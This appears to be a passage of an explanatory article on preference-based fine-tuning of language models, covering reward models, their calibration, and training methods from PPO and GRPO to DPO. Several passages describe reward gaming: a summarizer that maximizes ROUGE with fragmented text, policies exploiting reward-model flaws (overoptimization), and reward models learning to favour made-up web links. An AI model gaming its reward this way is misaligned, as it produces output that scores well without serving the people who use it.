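# Preference-based fine-tuning of language models for text generation, and the evidence on reward-model calibration

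## Why language models are trained on human comparisons of text

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model so that it writes text people like better. Developers show people two or more responses to the same prompt, record which one they pick, and collect a large number of these choices. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the choices to train a second model, called the reward model, to give any response a numerical score. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

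### What a language model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities along the way. With x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the response y:

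π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A language model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt, nearly all of which get a probability close to zero. In reinforcement learning, where a system acts, receives a reward and adjusts to get more of it, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a policy. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) described text generation in these terms, with the choice of the next word as the action and a reward that arrives only when the text is complete. Later training changes the model's behavior only by moving probability from some responses to others.

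The model's initial probabilities come from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, much of it from the web. This makes the model fluent, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page differs from following a user's instructions. For example, a page that opens with a question may well continue with more questions instead of an answer.

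One remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write example responses, or demonstrations, and training raises the probability of those texts token by token. This helps a good deal, and most preference training starts from a model already trained this way. But the objective does not directly target quality. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, observed that it makes no distinction between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym from the one in the demonstration. It also pushes the model to imitate every demonstration, including the sloppy ones.

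Another problem is what Ranzato and colleagues called exposure bias. During training, the model always continues text that a human wrote, but in use it continues its own output. One odd word can produce a context that its training never covered, and errors then accumulate.

Demonstrations also depend on the writer's skill. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that methods for inferring a goal from demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, but a person giving feedback need not be near-optimal at the task. For example, many people who could not write a good sonnet can tell which of two sonnets is better.

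### Rewarding an automatic score

Before 2019, researchers trying to reward text quality directly mostly used automatic scores. BLEU, for translations, and ROUGE, for summaries, measure how many short word sequences a text shares with a human-written reference. A program can compute them millions of times with little computing power, which suits reinforcement learning. Ranzato and colleagues trained models on both scores and beat their baselines, but they measured the improvement with the same two scores, so their results don't show whether readers would have noticed a difference.

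Two later experiments did ask readers to judge the output. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), researchers took an English–French system trained by imitation and trained it further with BLEU as the reward. BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating, on a scale from 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. This is weak evidence of a mismatch between BLEU and human judgment, because the raters saw only 500 sentences and the BLEU gain was small, but it led the researchers to leave reinforcement learning out of their experiments on production data.

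In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a summarizer of news articles with ROUGE as the reward. Its ROUGE-1 score rose from 38.30 to 41.16, but its readability, rated by humans from 1 to 10, fell from 6.76 to 4.18. One summary, of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, deteriorated into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation-trained model's summary of the same article, written in mostly complete sentences, scored 41.58.

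A model trained on a blend of the ROUGE reward and ordinary imitation got the best human grades (7.04 for readability), so the problem was using ROUGE as the only target, not reinforcement learning itself. Word overlap may be a tolerable measure of quality in text that wasn't optimized for it, but it stops being one when training optimizes for it strongly enough. The same danger remains when a learned reward model replaces ROUGE.

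### Why compare and not grade

People can judge texts by grading each one, say from 1 to 10, or by choosing between two. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early experiments people had trouble making consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. The paper's tests on synthetic tasks also suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as grades, even though a grade seems to carry more information.

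Grading text requires a fixed standard. Someone who grades a hundred dialogues has to mean the same thing by "4" at the end as at the start, as *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) points out, while someone who picks the better of two does not. Different people also use the same scale differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' average grades for aesthetic quality ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their share of extreme grades (a 1 or a 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings were closer to the group's consensus when they compared pairs. Language models have a similar weakness when they grade text. In *QuRating* (2024), GPT-3.5-turbo's judgments of writing style had a rank correlation with human judgments of 0.79 when it compared documents and 0.61 when it graded them one at a time.

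The evidence that comparisons work better than grades is not conclusive. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), 16 students graded 800 translations on a five-point scale and 14 others compared them in pairs. Agreement between raters was about equally poor, at 0.23 for grades and 0.24 for comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Correcting for each rater's personal use of the scale raised agreement on grades to 0.28, and it was also easier to learn a reward from grades than from comparisons. So much of the problem with grades is personal bias, which researchers can subtract if each rater grades many items. Still, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the common practice is to train on rankings, often keeping ratings as supplementary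 information.

Comparisons also have drawbacks. A choice between two texts doesn't show how good either one is. As Lambert notes, both answers may be wrong, and the label then marks only the less bad one. Preferences can also change depending on whether people grade responses or compare them directly. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that the two methods led to contradictory preferences for about 60% of the data. Ties account for some of that, because when the grades differed, they agreed with the direct comparison more often than not.

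### The pipeline

Stiennon and colleagues use the example of summarizing a Reddit post for someone who will not read it. In the post, a twenty-year-old man says he has his first ever date the next day. He and the girl will cycle half an hour to the beach. He is very nervous and wants tips on what to bring and what to do.

1. **Sample responses.** The current model writes a summary. After supervised fine-tuning it produced one that begins "Going on a date with a girl I met a few days ago" and asks what to bring. The poster's own summary can serve as a rival: "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified."
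2. **Collect comparisons.** A labeler reads the post and both summaries and picks the better. The model's version leaves out that this is a first date. The poster's version has the nerves, but a reader could take it to mean that he has just come out of a long relationship. Two careful labelers might well choose differently. The two summaries and the label make up one preference pair.
3. **Fit a reward model.** This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the chosen responses tend to score above the rejected ones. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons.
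4. **Train the policy.** The language model writes summaries of many posts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. A KL penalty, with a weight β, charges the policy for moving its distribution away from that of the reference model, which is the model as it stood when this step began. No human takes part.
5. **Evaluate.** People compare the new model's summaries with the old model's or with human-written ones. The reward model's own score cannot settle the matter, since step 4 consisted of pushing that score up.

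For the beach post, the model trained this way wrote "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach", followed by a request for tips and a mention of nerves. Developers can repeat the cycle with samples from the improved policy. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs.

### From experiments to standard practice

Kaufmann and colleagues trace training on human comparisons to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 for two narrow kinds of task, continuing a story in a given style and summarizing. A year later, Stiennon and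 colleagues also worked on summarization, but they used models of up to 6.7 billion parameters and monitored their labelers much more closely.

Ouyang and colleagues extended preference-based fine-tuning to general use in 2022. Their prompts came mostly from customers of OpenAI's API, who wanted stories, answers, brainstorming and rewrites as well as summaries. They used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning and 33,000 for the reward model to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT, released that November, and other developers of chat models adopted it.

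Developers now use other training signals alongside human judgment. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown outside the companies that make them. In mathematics, developers can build preference pairs without human judges by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. Summaries and condolence letters can't be checked this way, so training still needs a reward model to approximate a reader's judgment.

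### What the numbers mean

A reward model's scores can indicate how likely a labeler is to prefer one text over another, as well as which text ranks higher. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model so that the difference between two summaries' scores predicts the log odds that a labeler will judge the first one better. The logistic function converts that difference into a probability. If the poster's own summary scores 1.2 and the language model's scores 0.4, the difference of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that a labeler picks the poster's.

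That 69% can be checked in the same way as a weather forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the forecaster's other percentages hold up equally well. If it rains on only half of those days, the forecaster is overconfident, but may still be excellent at ranking days by their chance of rain. The test for a reward model is to gather the pairs to which it assigns about 69% and count how often people chose the response it scored higher.

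A reward model's predicted probability that people will prefer one text to another should often be well below 100%, because people disagree. The researchers on Stiennon's team agreed with one another on 73% of the comparisons they checked. Ziegler and colleagues agreed among themselves about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25%. A reward model that assigned 99% to its preferred text in every pair would overstate how much its labelers agree, even if it always picked the text that most of them preferred.

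Errors in the size of the reward model's scores can affect the trained model because step 4 weighs the score against the KL penalty. Doubling every score has the same effect on the objective as halving β. If scores were too large on some prompts and too small on others, training would change the policy a lot on the first group and barely change it on the second. This could happen even if the reward model ranked every pair correctly. Ranking errors, where the worse response gets the higher score, are a separate problem that uniformly rescaling the scores cannot fix. The confidence that the finished model expresses to its users is also a separate issue. A chat model that states 90% certainty and is right 60% of the time is badly calibrated, but that is a property of the policy and could arise even if the reward model's own probabilities were sound.

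## How a reward model is learned from comparisons

Fitting a reward model turns a list of human choices into a way of scoring texts that nobody has judged.

### What labelers see and record

Ziegler and colleagues hired labelers through the company Scale AI, showed them a prompt with four responses, and asked them to pick the best one. Showing four responses at once yields more information for each prompt a labeler reads. The researchers gave the labelers written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. They also gave 5% of the questions to five labelers each, so they could measure how often labelers agreed.

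Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected comparisons during conversations. A crowdworker typed a message to Anthropic's assistant, saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In a separate task, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more* harmful of the two, so the reply they did not pick is the better one in those pairs.

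Anthropic's interface let crowdworkers rate how strongly they preferred one response over the other. The researchers dropped every comparison with the weakest rating and weighted the rest equally. As a result, the dataset has no ties, and a slight preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. Dropping the near-ties also makes the crowdworkers' preferences look more decisive than they were.

The dataset contained about 160,000 comparisons, but roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. These workers weren't expected to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. A reward model trained on such labels will learn to reward made-up links if they help predict the workers' choices.

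The results also depend on which model wrote the responses. Ziegler and colleagues compared two ways of collecting data for summarizing Reddit posts. In one, labelers judged only responses from the original language model. In the other, they kept judging new responses from the policy as it trained, and the researchers kept refitting the reward model. Labelers preferred summaries from the second method 71% of the time. The two methods did equally well at continuing a story in a given style, which took only 5,000 comparisons. The second method probably did better on summarization because the policy learns to write texts very different from those the reward model was first trained on, and scores for unfamiliar texts are less reliable.

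### Putting a score on a language model

A language model converts the text so far into a vector of numbers, and its last layer turns that vector into a probability for every possible next token. In the version of GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used, the vector has 1,280 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. To make a reward model, they replaced the last layer with one that computes a weighted sum of the 1,280 entries. The reward model takes the prompt x and the response y as one text, and the weighted sum is the score, r(x, y).

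The new layer's weights start random, so the first scores are meaningless. The rest of the network starts as a copy of the pretrained language model, because judging a text requires understanding it. Training then adjusts the whole network.

### From choices to a loss function

Training needs a formula that connects scores to choices. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive it from a model of choice that economists also use. Suppose that a labeler who reads response A perceives its score plus a random error, perceives B in the same way with an independent error, and picks whichever seems higher. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, and the probability of picking A is

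P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The Bradley–Terry model places all responses to a prompt on a single scale, which is a stronger assumption than it may seem. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real preferences can violate this, and can even form cycles that no set of scores can represent. For example, a group of readers might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is friendlier, and C to A because it is shorter.

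The next step is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For pair i, write Δᵢ for the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The model gives that label a probability of σ(Δᵢ). If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms:

σ(Δ₁) × σ(Δ₂) × … × σ(Δ_N)

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which scores are best. Putting a minus sign in front turns the problem into minimization, and dividing by N gives an average per pair:

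loss = −(1/N) × [log σ(Δ₁) + log σ(Δ₂) + … + log σ(Δ_N)]

The standard loss for reward models is that of ordinary logistic regression, with the difference between two responses' scores as the input. Ziegler and colleagues used an extension to four responses, in which the probability of choosing a response is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four scores. With two responses, this formula is identical to logistic regression.

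If the reward model gives the poster's own summary of the beach post 1.4 and the language model's summary 0.4, the difference is 1.0. The predicted chance that a labeler picks the poster's summary is then σ(1.0), or 73%. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the labeler picks the poster's summary and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the labeler picks the language model's.

Training moves the scores in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount proportional to the loss's slope. After a vote for the poster's summary, the slope is 0.27 (one minus the predicted probability), and the update raises that summary's score and lowers the other. After a vote for the language model's summary, which was less expected, the slope is 0.73, so the update moves the scores the opposite way by almost three times as much.

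Suppose 100 people judge this pair and 73 choose the poster's summary. Their combined push is 73 × 0.27, or about 20, and the push from the other 27 is 27 × 0.73, also about 20. The two pushes cancel, so the difference stays at 1.0. If 90 people had chosen the poster's summary, the difference would have grown until the predicted probability reached 90%. This balance allows a difference in scores to predict the share of people who will choose each summary.

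### What the scores leave open

The loss depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt. If c is any number, adding it to every score for one prompt changes nothing:

(r(x, A) + c) − (r(x, B) + c) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Adding the same constant to both summaries' scores changes neither the predicted probability nor the loss, so they could score 1.4 and 0.4 or 101.4 and 100.4. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. Zeng and colleagues note that many reward functions therefore usually fit the data equally well, and the best one is unique only after someone fixes the score of a reference response.

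A summary that scores 3 isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 2, because the training objective does nothing to align scores across prompts. The offsets between prompts are unlikely to be extreme, since the same network scores them all, but reading a single score as a probability can still be badly misleading. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) applied the logistic function to the scores that Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong recent reward model, gave to individual answers. The result averaged 0.90, but only 47% of the answers were correct. This isn't evidence that the model's predictions about pairs are bad, because its training never tied a single score to the chance of being correct.

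Doubling all the scores would change the 73% prediction to 88%, so the labels determine the scale of the scores. But developers often change the scale afterwards for convenience. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the original language model's responses to prompts from the task. When they collected labels during training, they refitted the reward model 19 times, each time with a new random last layer. Without a fixed scale, the same KL penalty weight β could have had a strong effect after one refit and a weak effect after the next.

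Dividing reward scores by their standard deviation changes the probabilities they predict, while subtracting the mean does not, because it shifts every score by the same amount. If the raw scores have a standard deviation of 2, a difference of 1.0 becomes 0.5, and the logistic function returns 62% instead of the 73% the fitted model predicted. Multiplying the difference by 2 before applying the function recovers the 73%.

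The arbitrary offsets between prompts also affect the normalization. Suppose that scores have a variance of 1 among responses to the same prompt, and that the offsets add a variance of 3 across prompts. The total variance is 4, so dividing by the standard deviation halves every difference between scores. A reward model that makes the same predictions about every pair but has no offsets would keep its differences at full size. Under the same KL penalty, the differences from the first model would therefore have half as much weight relative to the penalty as those from the second.

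Bai and colleagues treat score differences as win probabilities and convert them to Elo points, the units used to rate chess players. A score difference of 1.0 is about 174 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons.

### What disagreement does to the scores

Labelers disagree a lot. The researchers on Ziegler's team picked the same response as one another about 60% of the time, but they matched the hired labelers only 38% of the time when judging sentiment and 46% when judging summaries. Guessing would give 25%. Some of the disagreement is inherent in the task, since even the researchers often disagreed with one another. Many of the responses were similar, and no answer was objectively right. The drop from 60% to 38% suggests that the hired labelers also understood the sentiment task differently or took less care over it. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on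 about 63% of pairs, which Bai and colleagues call poor. Guessing would give 50%.

An agreement rate gives an estimate of the score difference. If two people each independently pick A with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 63% implies that p is about 75%, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.1. This is only a guide, because real datasets mix easy pairs with hard ones, and Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers may have had different tastes.

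*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates disagreement caused by differing preferences from disagreement caused by careless labeling. It treats a careful label as a random draw from the population's preferences and a careless one as a coin flip. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, but labelers flip a coin on one label in five. Then A wins 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the labels, and the fitted score difference is 1.5 instead of the 2.2 that careful labeling would have given. The reward model still ranks A above B, but it understates how much people prefer A. The labels alone can't distinguish this case from one in which labelers are careful and 82% of people prefer A.

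Without any disagreement, the scores would have no natural limit. The table shows the loss on a single pair as the difference grows.

| Score difference | Predicted preference for the higher-scored response | Loss if the labeler agrees | Loss if the labeler disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 5.007 |
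| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 10.00005 |

If the reward model can rank every pair in the dataset the way its label does, the loss keeps falling toward zero as the score differences grow, but never reaches it. Doubling all the scores then always improves the fit, so no finite set of scores is best. Statisticians call such data perfectly separable. A few disagreements change this, because the loss on a pair ranked against its label grows roughly in proportion to the score difference. If a share q of labelers prefers response A to response B, the best difference between their scores is log(q / (1 − q)). That is 1.0 when q is 73%, 2.2 when it is 90% and 4.6 when it is 99%, and it becomes infinite only when everybody agrees.

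Noise in the labels keeps scores finite only as long as the network has to treat similar pairs alike. Most pairs have just one label, so they have no conflicting labels to fit. A large network that sees the same pairs many times can memorize which response won each one, even when the choice was essentially random. The data then becomes separable in practice, however much people disagreed, and the score differences start to grow.

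This is a good reason to stop training early. Ziegler and colleagues trained on their labels for only one pass to avoid overfitting, and Bai and colleagues typically did the same. However, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *REWARDBENCH 2* that more than one pass can help. Their benchmark mostly measures how often a reward model scores the best of several responses highest. Inflated score differences don't affect that, so the finding doesn't rule out that extra passes make the predicted probabilities less accurate. Other remedies change the loss. Label smoothing, for example, treats every label as slightly uncertain.

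A reward model can predict choices poorly because it misses information in the text, not only because the labels are noisy. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models as reward models on Anthropic's public comparison data. All ten scored below 0.74 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers also gave the models each response's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt, the best score rose to 0.84. All four inputs can be computed from text the models already had, so at least part of the original shortfall came from what the models failed to pick up, not from the labels.

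### Larger datasets, written critiques and rubrics

One way to improve on early reward models is to use the same method with far more data. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that the version of Skywork-Reward-V2 they tested learned from 26 million preference pairs, about 400 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues released in 2020. Having people label that many pairs would be too expensive, and the model's developers used both people and AI to curate them. The model has 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

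A scalar reward model had the highest average on RewardBench 2 in 2025, at 84.1. The benchmark mostly tests whether a reward model can pick the one good response among four, on tasks such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable general model that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as a judge, averaged 79.5. But Gemini scored higher in mathematics, 89.8 to 77.6, plausibly because it could work through the problem before judging, while a scalar reward model has to produce its score in a single pass.

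A generative reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and one or two responses, writes a critique, and then grades the response or picks the better of the two. A program extracts this verdict and uses it as the reward. DeepSeek-GRM first writes principles for judging the particular response, then writes a critique, and combines the verdicts from several attempts.

Agnihotri and Kapoor estimate that a judge that samples 8 to 32 critiques per answer needs 10 to 100 times more text generation. The judge's verdict also lacks the meaning that the Bradley–Terry loss gives to a score. If a judge gives one response an 8 and another a 7, the gap doesn't predict how many readers would prefer the first, unless somebody checks it against human choices. Language models used as judges also have their own biases, such as sensitivity to the order of the responses.

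Rubrics make judging more specific by splitting it into separate criteria. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training models that write research reports, a language model grades the report on each criterion from 0 to 4. A program rescales the grades to between 0 and 1, and the rubric score is their average, weighted by importance. A rubric for the beach post might give a weight of 3 to saying that this is a first date, 2 to mentioning the bike ride to the beach and 1 to asking for tips. A summary graded 4, 2 and 0 would then score (3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 6 = 0.67. In *DEEPRUBRIC* the rubric score makes up half of the total reward, and the rest comes from formatting, citations and the use of search tools.

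A rubric makes it easier to see why a response scored well. Its scores also stay between 0 and 1, so they can't inflate as Bradley–Terry scores can. But whoever chose the weights sets the scale. Raising the weight on the first date from 3 to 6 would change the score to 0.78 without any human comparison.

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek uses simple rules or test cases as the reward where a program can check the answer. For other tasks, it has replaced scalar reward models with rubric-based prompts and a generative reward model. The policy itself acts as that reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge as well as to write. DeepSeek says this makes the scoring highly robust and needs only a small set of human annotations, but gives no figures. A model that judges its own writing may overlook the same errors it missed while writing.

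The Kimi models, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still rely on comparisons, but a model makes them. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, Kimi K2 (2025) compares pairs of its own responses against a rubric, and its training also uses rewards that a program can verify. For *Kimi K3* (2026), an agent acting as judge writes a rubric for the task, then ranks the candidate responses in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

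*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds similar criteria in the reports on Qwen3 and GLM-5. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-playing include creativity, expressiveness and consistency over long dialogues. According to the survey, companies often document these practices only in part, so it is hard to say how much of the reward comes from rubrics.

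Agnihotri and Kapoor say that scalar reward models remain the default elsewhere. They also point out that none of the DeepSeek and Kimi reports on these generative judges states whether the judge's scores are calibrated. The Kimi K2 report lists better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work.

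## How the language model is trained on the preferences

Once developers have a reward, whether from a scalar model, a judge or a rubric, they train the language model to write text that scores well. If they maximized the score alone, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring response to each prompt, and that response might score well because of a flaw in the reward model (overoptimization). The standard objective therefore balances the score against a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

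### The objective and its optimum

For each prompt x, the goal is to find the policy π that maximizes

average of r(x, y) over the policy's responses − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, and the KL divergence is a sum over all possible responses:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The logarithm measures how much more likely a response has become. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to produce a response, the logarithm is 2.3. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models' distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

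This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Both parts of the objective are averages over the policy's responses, so they fit in one sum:

Σ π(y | x) × {r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]}

Since r equals β log e^(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y | x) × log {π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)]}

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms in the square brackets don't sum to 1 over all responses. Call their sum Z(x). Dividing by it gives a proper probability distribution:

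π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*. So the best policy is π*, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Zeng and colleagues note that economists use the same formula to model people whose limited capacity to process information keeps them close to a default choice.

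Suppose the reference model writes only two summaries of the beach post, each half the time, and the reward model scores them 1.4 and 0.4. With β = 1, the better summary becomes e^1, or about 2.7, times as likely as the other, so their probabilities are 73% and 27%. With β = 0.1, it becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely, and its probability is above 99.9%.

The penalty explains why 73% is the best stopping point when β is 1. Moving from 50% to 73% raises the average score by 0.23 and adds a KL divergence penalty of 0.11. Moving from 50% to 100% would raise the average score by 0.50 but add a penalty of 0.69. With β = 0.1, the penalty for moving to 100% would be only 0.07, so the best stopping point is close to 100%.

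The Bradley–Terry model also predicts that 73% of labelers will choose the better summary. The two figures match because, when β is 1 and two responses start out equally likely, the optimal policy writes them in the same proportions as labelers would choose them. As β gets smaller, the policy comes to write the preferred response almost every time, even if only a modest majority of labelers prefer it.

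The optimum also depends on the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model generated the better summary only 1% of the time, the optimal model would generate it 2.7% of the time with β = 1 and 99.6% with β = 0.1. A response that the reference model never generates keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

The formula also shows which reward-model errors affect the language model. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt has no effect, because the constant cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. Errors in the difference between scores do have an effect. With β = 1, if the reward model inflated the difference between the summaries from 1.0 to 2.0, the better one would have a probability of 88% instead of 73%. If it reversed the original difference and ranked the worse summary higher, the better one's probability would fall to 27%, and a smaller β would lower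 it further.

### Learning from sampled responses

Developers cannot compute π* directly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Even if they could, they would need a network that produces its probabilities token by token. They therefore sample responses, score them and adjust the network a little at a time.

The simplest such method is REINFORCE. The policy writes a response y, the reward model scores it, and the update changes the network's parameters in the direction that raises log π(y | x), by an amount proportional to the score. High-scoring responses get a bigger push than low-scoring ones. To include the KL penalty, developers usually subtract it from the score of each sampled response, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe:

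r(x, y) − β [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

REINFORCE is noisy. If the two summaries scored 101.4 and 100.4, which expresses the same preference as 1.4 and 0.4, every update would strongly raise the probability of whichever summary the policy happened to write. The better one would become more likely than the other only after many samples. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected score for that prompt, from every score. This reduces the noise without changing the average update, because probabilities must sum to 1 and so pushing every response up equally has no effect on average. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage.

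Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, trains another network to supply the baseline. This critic predicts the eventual reward from the prompt and the tokens so far, which gives each token its own advantage. PPO also limits how much one batch of samples can change the policy. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and does not count any gain from moving the ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, if a token has a positive advantage and starts at a probability of 10%, the objective stops increasing once the probability reaches 12%.

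PPO's critic takes up a lot of memory. Zeng and colleagues report an argument that it is also unnecessary for fine-tuning language models, because the updates aren't noisy enough to justify PPO's safeguards. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) doesn't use a critic. The policy generates several responses to the same prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average score of the others.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) also compares responses to the same prompt, but subtracts the mean score of the whole group from each response's score. The original version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The table shows the advantages for four summaries with scores of 1.4, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1.

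| Score | RLOO | GRPO without division | GRPO with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | +0.93 | +0.70 | +1.41 |
| 0.9 | +0.27 | +0.20 | +0.40 |
| 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −0.61 |
| 0.1 | −0.80 | −0.60 | −1.21 |

With four responses, RLOO's advantages are always 4/3 of those from GRPO without division, so the two move the policy in the same direction. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a bigger difference. If the four scores were 0.77, 0.72, 0.67 and 0.64, the gaps between them would be a tenth as large but the last column would stay the same, so a trivial difference in quality would move the policy as much as a large one.

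When GRPO divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's scores, doubling all the scores for a prompt does not change the advantages. This protects training from some scale errors, but it also discards what the reward model learned from the Bradley–Terry loss about how strongly people prefer one response. GRPO does not divide the KL penalty, which is a separate term, so in the units of the original scores the effective penalty weight is β times the group's standard deviation. A prompt whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 therefore gets a tenth of the effective penalty weight of a prompt where it is 0.5.

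Not all developers divide by the standard deviation. Zeng and colleagues include this step in their description of GRPO, but Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, subtract only the mean. They also drop the original method's division by response length, which they found less stable. With or without division by the standard deviation, a group produces no update if all its responses have the same score. Identical scores are common in mathematics, where a program marks each answer right or wrong and a problem may be too easy or too hard for the model. Without division by the standard deviation, the policy also learns slowly from groups whose rewards vary little.

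GRPO doesn't need a critic, but it needs a source of rewards, which can be a reward model or a program that checks answers.

### Best-of-n, which needs no training

Best-of-n leaves the language model unchanged. For each prompt, the reference model generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

With the two equally likely summaries, best-of-2 returns the better one 75% of the time, because it fails only when both samples are the worse one. Best-of-4 returns it 94% of the time. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring sample, so only the ranking of the scores matters. Errors in their scale have no effect, but ranking errors can do more harm as the number of samples grows. This makes best-of-n useful for testing a reward model separately from the training algorithm.

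Best-of-n also limits how far the output can drift from the reference model. A response that scores higher than a fraction u of the reference model's responses becomes about n × u^(n−1) times as likely, so no response becomes more than n times as likely. If there are no ties, averaging the logarithm of that factor gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.9 for n = 128.

The drawback of best-of-n is the compute needed to generate n responses to every query. Rafailov and colleagues used it as a strong baseline and found that its performance on dialogue leveled off at about 128 responses per query. They considered it impractical even with a moderate n.

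### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without fitting a reward model first. Rafailov and colleagues started from the formula for the optimal policy and solved it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the one that nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Writing A for the response that the labeler chose and B for the rejected one, the loss on a pair becomes

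−log σ(β log [π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)])
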